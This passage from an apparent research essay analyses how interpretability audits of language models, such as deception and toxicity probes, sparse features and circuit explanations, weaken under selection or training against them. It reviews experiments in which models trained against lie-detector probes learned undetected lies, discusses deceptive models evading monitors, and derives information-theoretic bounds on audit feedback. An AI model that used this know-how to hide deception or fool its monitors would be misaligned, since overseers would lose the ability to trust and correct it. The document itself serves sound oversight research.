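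Researchers can check for this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did so for probes that read people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. They swapped the part of the activations along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's. For an ordinary least-squares probe, the squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. For a probe with a penalty on large weights, it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got by searching directly for a direction that changes the answer. Yet the least-squares probe had the lower error on the data used to fit the probes, 0.07 against 0.25.

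The reason lies in how much weight a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. Sampling noise is one source of such accidents, but the same failure occurred in a toy model where the researchers had every possible input, so it can't be the only one. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work, and not just by how well the probe reads.

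Sparse features and neurons can have the same weakness. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that a small Gemma model's activations perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. But the model didn't refuse to answer more often when they amplified a sparse feature that responded to unknown names by up to 50 times, or when they switched off the 500 neurons that best separated the two groups. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 sparse autoencoders and found only a weak association (a rank correlation of about 0.3) between how interpretable their features were and how useful those features were for changing a model's behaviour.

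Sometimes the same direction works for both reading and changing a model's behaviour. In the same Gemma model, Galeone and colleagues found a direction that showed whether the model was going to wrap its output in code formatting, and pushing along that direction stopped the model from doing so. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations, but a probe for "unknown" answers changed behaviour almost as strongly as the best alternative in two of the three models.

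These experiments show that a reading and a behaviour can diverge, but none of them trained a model against the signal. Such training seems likely to cause this divergence where possible, since a direction that nothing depends on is easy to change. Circuit-level explanations should be less vulnerable, because researchers test them by intervening. The simplest protection is to choose among models without modifying them, as discard and resample does. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that causal effects disappear when people use the proxy only to choose among options.

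### Adversarial: a model with reason to look clean

The adversarial form is the least well understood. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim said his paper with Garrabrant had made clear that this form needed more work. It can also involve any of the other forms, since an agent that wants to defeat a measure may exploit noise, unusual cases or a weak causal link.

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) compares two threats to an interpretability tool. One is gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, when the audit's score is part of the loss. The other is a deceptive model, by which Hubinger means one that looks aligned because it is playing along with a training process it understands well enough to manipulate.

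Hubinger expects a deceptive model to be a harder opponent than gradient descent, even though gradient descent acts on the model's internals more directly than the model itself can, and training usually takes far more computation than running the finished model. Gradient descent works by small, local steps, so researchers who understood training well enough could check whether each step had improved the model or only fooled the tool. A deceptive model might plan as well as a person or better. It could also make general changes to how it thinks, even if it knew very little about the audit and didn't know how the network encodes its thoughts.

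Hubinger compares this to lie detectors, and guesses that people could learn to beat any detector neuroscience can currently build, possibly just by reasoning about how it works. The analogy is imperfect, because researchers have better access to a network's neurons than to a person's, but a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

This is a judgement about models that may not exist yet, whereas gradient descent acts whenever developers train on a score. There is some early evidence about how well models can control their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions can change how strongly a model represents a concept internally. But *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects in a few open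 models, none of which learned to lower a safety monitor's score. Those models had at most 32 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

If deceptive models are possible, they also undermine tools that work only on honest ones. Hubinger points out that auditors couldn't tell whether such a tool works on the model they are auditing. A clean result would depend on an assumption that the audit can't check. Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) lists the key assumption behind each of four kinds of evaluation, but gives only three question marks for those based on understanding a model's internals.

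Keeping the audit secret may help against a weak adversary, but Garrabrant doubts it would help against a superintelligent one. Hubinger suggests looking early in training for something deception requires, such as planning far ahead, before a deceptive model exists that could hide it. This works only if deception can't develop without that prerequisite. A tool that stayed correct even when developers trained on its output would protect better against gradient descent, but Hubinger considers robustness to a deceptive model a separate and harder problem.

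The table shows how each of the four forms applies to each of the four kinds of signal. "Measured" means that an experiment has tested for the weakness, and "argued" means that the weakness is inferred only from how the signal works. None of the experiments selected or retrained models against the signal, so their results show where a signal could fail but not how quickly it would.

| Form | Probe | Sparse dictionary features | Circuit-level explanation | Full mechanistic account |
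|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Measured: 18.9% of deceptive runs caught when 1% of neutral turns raise an alarm (*AgentDecept*) | Measured: one label often covers many features (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*) | Argued: several tests reduce noise if their errors are independent | Argued: noise limited by the stated error |
| Extremal | Measured: ranking reversed on conversations unlike the training examples (Jayabahu) | Argued: a dictionary learned on ordinary activations may fit unusual ones badly | Argued: may hold only for the inputs tested | Argued: exposed only outside the stated range |
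| Causal | Measured: an accurate probe can read directions the model doesn't use (Emneby and colleagues) | Measured: amplifying a feature left refusals unchanged (Galeone and colleagues) | Argued: less exposed, because interventions test the cause | Argued: least exposed, because it describes the computation itself |
| Adversarial | Measured: no model tested learned to lower a monitor's score (Baldelli and colleagues) | Argued: exposed if a model can change which features are active | Argued: harder to satisfy, but open wherever the explanation is partial | Argued: exposed if auditors check only part of it |

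## Counting the bits that selection uses and the audit gives away

To compare how quickly signals fail under selection, researchers need a measure of how much selection the developers have applied. The usual unit is the bit. If developers keep a fraction *q* of the candidate models and discard the rest, the selection costs

log₂(1/*q*) bits

so keeping half of the models costs one bit, keeping a quarter costs two, and keeping one in a thousand costs about ten. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed this measure for optimisation in general. It takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and uses that fraction as *q*. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result is worth log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

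The number of bits that selection uses limits how much it can change the mix of models. Keeping a fraction *q* of the models can multiply the share of any kind of model by at most 1/*q*, so each bit allows at most one doubling. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass the test, so keeping only those uses 2.5 bits and can multiply a share by up to 5.6. The unsound models that pass go from 9% of the total to 50%, which is the largest increase possible.

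Most of those 2.5 bits do nothing for soundness. The standard way to split them up is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the models kept, of the logarithm of how much more common each has become. If people look only at soundness, half of the kept models are of a kind that has become five times as common (10% to 50%), and the other half are of a kind that has become 0.56 times as common (90% to 50%). This gives

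½ log₂(5) + ½ log₂(0.56) = 0.7 bits

Selection uses the other 1.7 bits to choose which sound and which unsound models survive, and it uses nearly all of them to pick out the one unsound model in ten that the test misses.

Training on the test is not bound by this limit, because it makes new models instead of choosing among existing ones. In MacDermott's example, it raises the unsound models that pass from 9% to 90%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure does not include the number of trials. That is a fair warning for audits, because the bits measure how unusual the final model is, not how easily the developers got to it.

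### The best of *n*

Developers might instead train *n* models and keep the one with the best reading. Suppose they could rank every model that their training might produce, and let *u* be the fraction of these that a given model beats. For a model picked at random, *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of *n*, the other *n* − 1 models must all rank lower, so a model at rank *u* becomes *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as common as before. Averaging the logarithm of that over the possible winners gives

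KL = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

because ln *u* averages −1/*n* for the winner. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. For *n* = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits. Keeping exactly the top sixteenth of all models would cost 4 bits. The best of 16 costs less because a batch can be poor, and its winner has only a 64% chance of being in the top sixteenth.

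Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound when the best of *n* answers is picked. Many papers on language models had treated it as exact. The formula is accurate when the same outcome is unlikely to come up twice, which requires *n*² times the probability of the most likely outcome to be far below 1. It can be badly wrong when there are few possible outcomes. For example, with two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other, the true value never exceeds ln 2, or one bit, however large *n* is, because further samples change almost nothing once the better outcome is almost certain to turn up.

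The same reasoning applies to a pass/fail audit, which has only two possible results. If 18% of models pass and the developers don't care which passing model they get, selection can't exceed 2.5 bits. The formula would give 9.5 bits for 2,000 models, but the extra models would add almost nothing.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured reward over-optimisation by plotting the true score against the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-*n* to improve the true score and, later, to lower it, so the damage per nat depends on the optimisation method. The relationship between the proxy score and the true score was similar for the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the true score.

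How much selection a score can support also depends on how much information went into making it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, separate this from the amount of optimisation. Their proxy score comes from *M* comparisons in which a judge said which of two answers was better, and the optimised model may move at most *K* nats from the original. If the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain in true reward is at most

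σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once *K* passes roughly ln(*pM*), further optimisation can't extract more true reward, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good, and it risks over-optimising the proxy.

To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion weights to supply the true reward and trained smaller proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. With the smallest proxy and noise-free comparisons, the peak true reward followed √(ln *M*) very closely (R² = 0.992), where *M* is the number of comparisons. ln *M* fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), and only the larger proxies' results distinguished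 the two curves. Both curves rise very slowly, and both fitted clearly better than the steeper ones. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

Nobody has tested this law on audit tools. If a similar law holds for probes, doubling a probe's labelled examples would support only about one more bit of selection.

### Two meanings of bandwidth

The bits counted so far measure what developers do to the population of models. How much the audit gives developers to work with is a separate quantity. Calling it the audit's "bandwidth" is ambiguous, because the word could mean either the feedback bits, which measure how much information about the audit's results reaches the person or process adjusting the model, or the number of independent conditions a model must meet to pass.

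An audit can have many conditions and few feedback bits, or the reverse. If auditors check thirteen points along the path from the test report to the brake assistant's answer, and then tell the developers only "pass" or "fail", the audit has thirteen conditions and one feedback bit. If they instead give the developers the deception probe's score as a 16-digit binary number, it has one condition and sixteen feedback bits.

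If an unsound model has an even chance of looking sound at each of the thirteen points, and the points are independent, it passes all of them with probability 2⁻¹³, or about 1 in 8,000. Each additional point halves that probability, and each bit of feedback can at most double it.

### Counting the possible final models

Researchers often set aside a holdout set of examples to use only for checking a finished result. If they check repeatedly and adjust their work in between, the holdout set stops being a fair test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have an expected accuracy above 50% on new data. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated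 with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to choose which chance correlations to keep.

One of their remedies is to count the bits that the analyst learns from the holdout set. If everything learned fits into *k* bits, the analyst could have learned at most 2^*k* different things, so at most 2^*k* analyses could come next. Suppose that each of these, if fixed in advance, would go wrong on a random holdout set with probability at most β. Then the analysis that actually comes next goes wrong with probability at most 2^*k* × β.

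Dwork and colleagues don't discuss interpretability audits, but the argument carries over in three steps:

1. The auditors draw their test inputs at random and keep them secret. For any one unsound model, fixed before the draw, the chance of a false clean is at most *d*.
2. The developers receive *k* answers of *b* bits each. If everything else that affects their choices stays fixed, including the random numbers in training, the final model depends only on those answers. There are at most 2^(*kb*) possible sequences of answers, and so at most 2^(*kb*) possible final models.
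3. The audit would wrongly clear each of these with probability at most *d*. The chance that it would wrongly clear at least one of them can't be more than the sum of the separate chances.

Therefore

P(the final model is unsound and passes) ≤ 2^(*kb*) × *d*

The argument holds however the developers use the answers, whether they are careless or deliberately trying to beat the audit.

The table shows how the bound grows as the developers learn more before the final result. It uses an invented *d* of 0.0001, close to the value for the thirteen-condition audit.

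| What the developers learn | Possible final models | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.01% |
| Pass or fail for up to ten rounds, stopping at the first pass | 10 | 0.1% |
| Ten pass/fail answers, of which at most two are passes | 56 | 0.6% |
| Ten pass/fail answers in any order | 1,024 | 10% |
| One 16-bit score | 65,536 | No limit |
| Twenty 16-bit scores in each of ten rounds | 2³²⁰⁰ | No limit |

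The risk from ten one-bit answers depends heavily on when the developers stop. If they stop at the first pass, they reach the third model only by failing twice, so ten rounds allow only ten final models. If they carry on after a pass, perhaps to add a new skill, they could end up with a different model for each of the 1,024 patterns of passes and fails. There are far fewer patterns if passes are rare. With at most two passes in ten answers, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of count for their SparseValidate method, which lets an analyst ask many yes/no questions of a holdout set as long as one of the two answers is rare.

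"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%. The bound then provides no assurance, but this isn't evidence that the audit has failed. With this *d*, the bound stops being useful after the thirteenth bit, so a single 16-bit score is too much. Most tools would reach that point sooner. If *d* were 0.43, the *AgentDecept* probe's miss rate at its 2% threshold, any two pass/fail answers would be enough.

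In machine learning competitions, entrants may submit thousands of classifiers and see a public score for each. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A record of the rounds in which the score changed, with the new scores, is therefore enough to reconstruct the whole history. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, their formula gives at most 184 bits for 1,000 submissions, while releasing every score to the nearest tenth would take about 3,500 bits. In their analysis, the leaderboard's worst error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

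Auditors could copy this rule and report a new reading only when a retrained model clearly improves on the last one. But 184 bits would be far too many for the audit in the table. A competition can give away that many because its holdout set may contain 10,000 independent examples. The chance that one fixed classifier's measured error is wrong by more than 0.1 is then less than 1 in 2²⁸⁷, compared with 1 in 2¹³ for the audit. Auditors would need far more independent tests of the same model before they could report results as freely as a leaderboard does.

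### Information about the tool's errors

The counting bound treats every feedback bit as one that could help an unsound model to pass. In practice, much of the feedback will be about real faults in the model, and developers need that information to repair them. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, count only the information that comes from a measurement's errors. Suppose an analyst has many measurements, each with a random error whose typical size is σ, and picks one to report. If the errors aren't heavy-tailed, the reported value is too high on average by at most

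σ × √(2*I*)

where *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between the errors and the choice. It measures how much someone who knew all the errors could tell about which measurement the analyst would pick.

An analyst can use a lot of data and still keep *I* at zero. In one of their examples, the analyst chooses the biological marker whose readings vary the most and reports its average. For normally distributed data, the variation in a sample carries no information about the error in its average, so this choice introduces no bias.

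Their result also relates the bias to the number of bits of selection. If the measurements are pure noise and the analyst keeps the top fraction *q*, the bias is at most σ × √(2 ln(1/*q*)), or about 1.2σ times the square root of the number of bits, so quadrupling the bits can double the bias.

The bias is smaller when the models' true scores differ. In the earlier example of regressional effects, true scores had a standard deviation of 10 and the noise had a standard deviation of 5. If developers keep the model with the best reading out of 16, then under the bound, that reading could be up to 11.8 points too high on average. The actual average error is about 4 points, because differences in true scores largely determine which model is selected.

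This bound applies to the average error, but a false clean may be a rare event. Dwork and colleagues warn that low mutual information doesn't keep rare events rare. Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if a procedure that usually reveals nothing about the data occasionally reveals a great deal. By their formula, one bit of mutual information could raise the probability of a bad event from 0.01% to as much as 3.8%, while a single answer that is always one bit long can raise it only to 0.02%. Counting answers is a cruder method, but it gives audits the stronger guarantee if the answers are short.

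### Blind spots

The counting bound covers errors that depend on chance, such as an unlucky draw of test inputs. It assumes that any particular unsound model would fail almost every version of the audit that the auditors might have drawn. MacDermott's 10% pass rate for unsound models doesn't establish this, because it is an average over models. It could mean that each unsound model passes one draw in ten, or that one unsound model in ten passes every draw because it represents deception in a way that the tool can't read. In the second case, *d* is 1 for the models that pass, and the bound gives no guarantee even before the developers receive any feedback.

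Fresh test inputs don't help with such a blind spot if the same probe reads the resulting activations. The tool's average miss rate, which is 10% in both cases, doesn't reveal the blind spot either.

Developers may also need very little information to reach a blind spot. In the earlier example of retraining until clean, developers knew only that a model had failed, yet they ended up concealing the problem in at least a quarter of the flagged models. If a certain kind of retraining nearly always moves a model into the blind spot, a single "fail" that leads developers to use it is enough.

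Training on the score makes this more likely because it in effect gives the training algorithm the whole tool, rather than just a few of its answers. The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes a 2025 warning by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the bits of optimisation pressure from an interpretability technique "precious" and urged developers never to train on them. The counting bound supports using those bits sparingly, but only when the tool's errors are mostly random. If the tool has a blind spot that training can easily reach, there may be no number of bits that is safe to use.

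### Many conditions and one answer

If an audit has *c* independent conditions, and an unsound model has an even chance of meeting each one, then *d* is 2^(−*c*) and the bound becomes

2^(*kb* − *c*)

This suggests that an audit can use a rich signal without revealing much to the developers. With thirty conditions and ten pass/fail answers, the risk is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If the auditors report all thirty results separately in each of the ten rounds, the developers receive 300 bits and the bound no longer limits the risk, even though the audit checks the same conditions. None of the researchers cited here makes this argument about interpretability, and no experiment has tested it.

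Reporting a separate result for each condition can make an audit much easier to defeat. Suppose an audit tests thirty conditions, and each time developers retrain a flagged model, every condition they try to change has an even chance of looking innocent afterward, while the fault itself remains. If they know which conditions failed, they can change only those, and all thirty will look innocent after about six rounds on average. If they know only that the model failed, they have to change all thirty each time until all of them look innocent in the same round, which would take about a billion rounds.

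Real conditions are unlikely to be this independent. Thirty features that all depend on the same internal representation of deceit may change together, and so count as little more than one condition. Auditors can also easily break a rule to report only pass or fail by accident. For example, an auditor who mentions in conversation that the problem was in the "reassuring tone" feature gives away several more bits.

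The larger drawback is that "fail" gives developers almost no information about what to repair. *Putting up Bumpers* relies on developers finding out what went wrong, which a bare verdict makes harder. Dwork and colleagues face a similar problem with SparseValidate, which can reveal that a result is wrong but not what the right value is. They suggest that a separate dataset, used only for getting corrected estimates, will often be the more economical solution. An audit could similarly use two sets of checks. Developers would see everything in the first set and use it to find and fix faults. The auditors would keep the second set private and report only whether the model passed.

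## Probes: one reading from the activations

A linear probe turns the activations at one point in a model into a single number. If *a* is the list of activations and *d* is its length, the score is

score = *w* · *a* + *b* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*_d *a*_d + *b*

Researchers usually find the weights *w* and the offset *b* by logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as closely as possible. They then choose the threshold using further labelled examples. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

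### One condition, thousands of dimensions

In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that several of these experiments use, each layer has 4,096 activations for every token. The probe divides that space with one flat boundary and accepts everything on one side. An activation vector on the other side can cross by moving a distance of (score − threshold)/|*w*| along *w*. Movement in the other 4,095 directions, those at right angles to *w*, doesn't change the score, so training can change much of what the model represents without affecting the probe's reading.

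The simplest way for retraining to make a probe fail is to shift all its scores by the same amount. In an invented example, the brake assistant's deceptive answers score +4 on average, its honest ones score −4, and the threshold is 0. If retraining lowers every score by 8, the averages become −4 and −12. The AUROC doesn't change, because the answers keep the same ranking, but nearly every deceptive answer now scores below the threshold and is classified as honest. An auditor who checks only the AUROC after retraining would miss this failure.

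In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) added a harmfulness probe's score to the training loss of two chat models that didn't refuse harmful requests. When they kept the probe fixed, its part of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the probe's boundary and were still separable from each other.

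The other simple change is a rotation, where the model starts to represent the property along a different direction. Probes tolerate a surprising amount of rotation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on the original set of prompts changed by no more than 0.027.

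Geometry helps explain this. If the probe points from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one, a 35° rotation still leaves cos 35°, or 82%, of the gap between the two averages along the probe's direction. If the scores are normally distributed and their spread doesn't change, an AUC of 0.98 would fall only to 0.95, and it would reach chance only at 90°. Nobody had trained Tsatsos's models against the probe, though, so the result shows that probes can keep working after ordinary further training, but not that they keep working under selection.

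Probes can also detect the same property using many different directions in the activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes for toxic language on the same layer of one model, each using a separate sample of 500 of the model's answers. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 76°. A clean reading from one probe is therefore weak evidence that the other nine would also be clean, at least once the model has been trained against that one.

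### One token or a whole response

An answer has many tokens, each with its own activations, so the makers of a probe must also decide which tokens to use. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used only the final token's activations, by which point the model has processed the whole answer. Wehner and Fritz averaged the activations over all the tokens the model had generated. Other probes score every token and keep the highest score.

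Suppose the brake assistant gives a 200-token answer in which ten tokens contain the lie. Those ten score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.09, which looks harmless, and it drops further if the assistant adds more harmless text. The maximum is 0.9 however long the answer is. But using the maximum makes false alarms more likely, because one high-scoring token is enough to cause one. If one harmless token in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and these errors are independent, 18% of honest 200-token answers will trigger a false alarm, and 33% of 400-token ones will.

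A probe that reads single tokens can also respond to a word rather than to what the answer does. When one of Libon and colleagues' retrained models answered a request about bombs with a harmless dessert recipe, a newly fitted probe scored the word "bomb" highest.

A compromise is attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) adopted it after early experiments in which probes that averaged across tokens or used only the last one were highly sensitive to response length and became unreliable as responses grew during training. Purely per-token scores didn't combine well over long responses. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that some probe designs are more robust than others and that evading a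 monitor can reduce a model's performance on a complex task.

Pooling adds less protection than one might expect from the number of tokens. Taking the maximum over 200 tokens imposes 200 conditions, but they all use the same *w*, so one shift along *w* can satisfy them all.

### A lie detector in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or only better at lying undetected. They imagined a developer with two kinds of labeller: cheap ones, who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and expensive ones, who recognise lies. The lie detector, a probe, decides which answers go to the expensive labellers.

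For this they built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that the facts contradict. In one example, an internal log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

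Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. A lie that the probe missed got a reward of 2, a truthful answer got 1, and a lie that the probe caught got −1. The probability of preferring the lie in a pair was

e^(reward of lie) / (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

which is 73% for a missed lie. For a caught one the formula gives 12%, although the paper says 5%.

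Under these rewards, if the probe catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* on average. This exceeds the truthful reward of 1 only when *t* is below a third. At higher detection rates, a model gains from lying only if it has learned which lies the probe misses.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the labels using either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or GRPO. DPO trains the model on the fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In GRPO, a separate reward model first learns the labellers' preferences. The language model then writes eight answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The model can therefore get feedback on lies it writes during GRPO training, but not during DPO training.

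With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers depended sharply on the probe's detection rate. When the probe caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. When it caught 57%, 93% of the answers were deceptive, and nearly all of those scored below the threshold used in training. The change came at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%, below which more than 85% of answers were deceptive. That is far above a third, so the models must have learned to distinguish lies the probe misses from those it catches.

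Before this training, the probe caught 57% of lies with very few false alarms, so nearly all truthful answers passed it but only 43% of lies did. Each pass was therefore evidence that the answer was truthful, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/0.43, or 2.3. After the training, lies passed almost as often as truthful answers, so the ratio was close to 1.

Many of the deceptive model's lies still scored well above truthful answers, though below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

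With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, and was 15% in a run where the probe caught 82% of lies. But the original Llama model already gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions, so DPO mostly failed to teach the model to lie, rather than teaching it to be honest. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to limited exploration, because a model that sees a single fixed pair for each question has little chance to learn what distinguishes a missed lie from a caught one.

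The KL penalty mattered too, but mainly when the probe was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 68%, GRPO with a weak penalty produced around 90% undetected lies, and strengthening the penalty reduced deception towards zero. At a detection rate of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. Under the weakest penalty, the answers collapsed into a single template, so a person reading a few of them would have noticed something wrong. DPO's results hardly changed with the penalty.

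A few more points of detection matter so much partly because the reward model needs examples of successful lies to learn what they look like, and a better probe leaves fewer of them. When Cundy and Gleave substituted a reward model that learned from the exact rewards, the probe had to catch about 15 percentage points more lies before training produced honest models. They doubt that the shortage of examples is the whole explanation, since deception rose much faster than the reward model's ability to recognise missed lies. Still, the 15-point increase suggests that a detection threshold found with one reward model won't be high enough for a better one.

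The labelling step used tens of thousands of the probe's verdicts. That is far too much feedback for the counting bound to guarantee that the probe would hold up. But exceeding the bound didn't mean the probe would fail, and some of the trained models were mostly honest.

Cundy and Gleave took all their reported probe readings for detected and undetected lies by running the trained model's text through the original model. Training could therefore change what the model said, but not the activations that a given text produced. The probe missed lies because of how they were worded, not because the trained model had concealed them in its own activations. An audit that reads the retrained model's activations could fail in either way, and the study tested only the first.

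They also built a detector from sparse dictionary features. They picked 1,598 features whose descriptions included words such as "lie" or "deceit", summarised each one over the whole answer, and trained a logistic regression on these summaries. Its AUC was 0.903, against 0.993 for the probe on raw activations. The probe was also clearly better when both had only 300 labelled examples, even though features already chosen for relevance might be expected to help when labels are scarce. Both detectors were tested before any selection, so the comparison can't show which would hold up longer, but the sparse one would have started out missing more lies.

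### Larger models and unprompted lies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and on Qwen models. They used a method closely related to GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point. They found the same main result, that probes with high detection rates led to mostly honest models.

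Larger models also gave fewer undetected lies. When the probe caught 99% of lies in training, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest, which was trained only once. A lie counted as undetected unless the probe gave it a probability of deception above 99.9%, so a lower threshold would have caught some of these lies.

The larger models were less deceptive even before the reinforcement learning began, Hollinsworth and colleagues found, so this isn't clear evidence that probes last longer in larger models. The probes did become slightly more accurate with model size. In a regression, a model's initial level of deception and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually had effects of similar size. At lower detection rates, the larger reward models had learned that preference better, as Cundy and Gleave had feared.

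The more serious problems appeared when the lies differed from those used to train the probe. A probe trained on another dataset and set to catch 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers. Auditors could raise the threshold to reduce these false alarms, but they would then miss more lies.

The probe also did very well on lies the researchers had instructed the models to tell, but performed at or near chance on lies the models told without being asked, though the sample of those was small. If the result holds, a clean reading from this probe would have a likelihood ratio near 1 for the kind of lie an audit most needs to find, even before any selection or retraining. DolusChat's pairs are useful for studying what training does to a probe, but they may be little help in judging how well the probe detected real deception before that training.

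### Toxicity probes in fine-tuning

Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of using a probe's score. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labeled each response as toxic or not, and the researchers trained the probes on those labels.

In the preference experiment, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The answer with the lowest probe score was labeled preferred and the one with the highest was labeled rejected, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. A comparison used pairs chosen by the text classifier alone. In the supervised experiment, the model was trained to predict the toxic comments, with the probe's estimated probability of toxicity added to the loss. This trained the model directly on the probe's score, since the training algorithm could trace how each weight affected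 it.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC of the probe used in training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, pairs from the text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Supervised, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 (for comparison) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

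Before training, the toxicity rate was 22% to 23%. Preference training with the probe reduced the rate, and the probe still worked afterward. Supervised training on toxic text raised the rate. Adding the probe to the loss did little to limit the increase, and it lowered that probe's AUC from 0.974 to 0.942. Probes retrained on the new activations reached 0.973, so the toxic answers were still linearly separable, but along a slightly different direction.

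Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserved detection because the model had to distinguish preferred from rejected answers, and the features the probe reads are useful for that. In supervised training, the gradient runs through both the probe and the activations, so training can lower the probe's score directly.

The second half of this explanation is more convincing. In the preference experiment, the probe scored answers from the base model before training began, and the loss did not reward changing the probe's reading of a given text. There was therefore little reason for the probe to fail, whether or not those features were useful to the model.

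In the first row, held-out probes surprisingly lost the most accuracy, although no probe had taken part in training. A fall in a probe's accuracy is therefore not by itself a sign of evasion. The retrained probes did even worse, at 0.770, which doesn't fit Wehner and Fritz's conclusion that retraining consistently restores detection. This may be because the new probes had too few toxic answers to learn from. If they were retrained on 500 answers, as before, and 11% were toxic, each had only about 55 toxic answers.

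These results come from one run per condition, and each toxicity rate is based on 100 prompts. A rate of 14% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the gaps between 11% and 14% and between 35% and 38% could easily be sampling noise.

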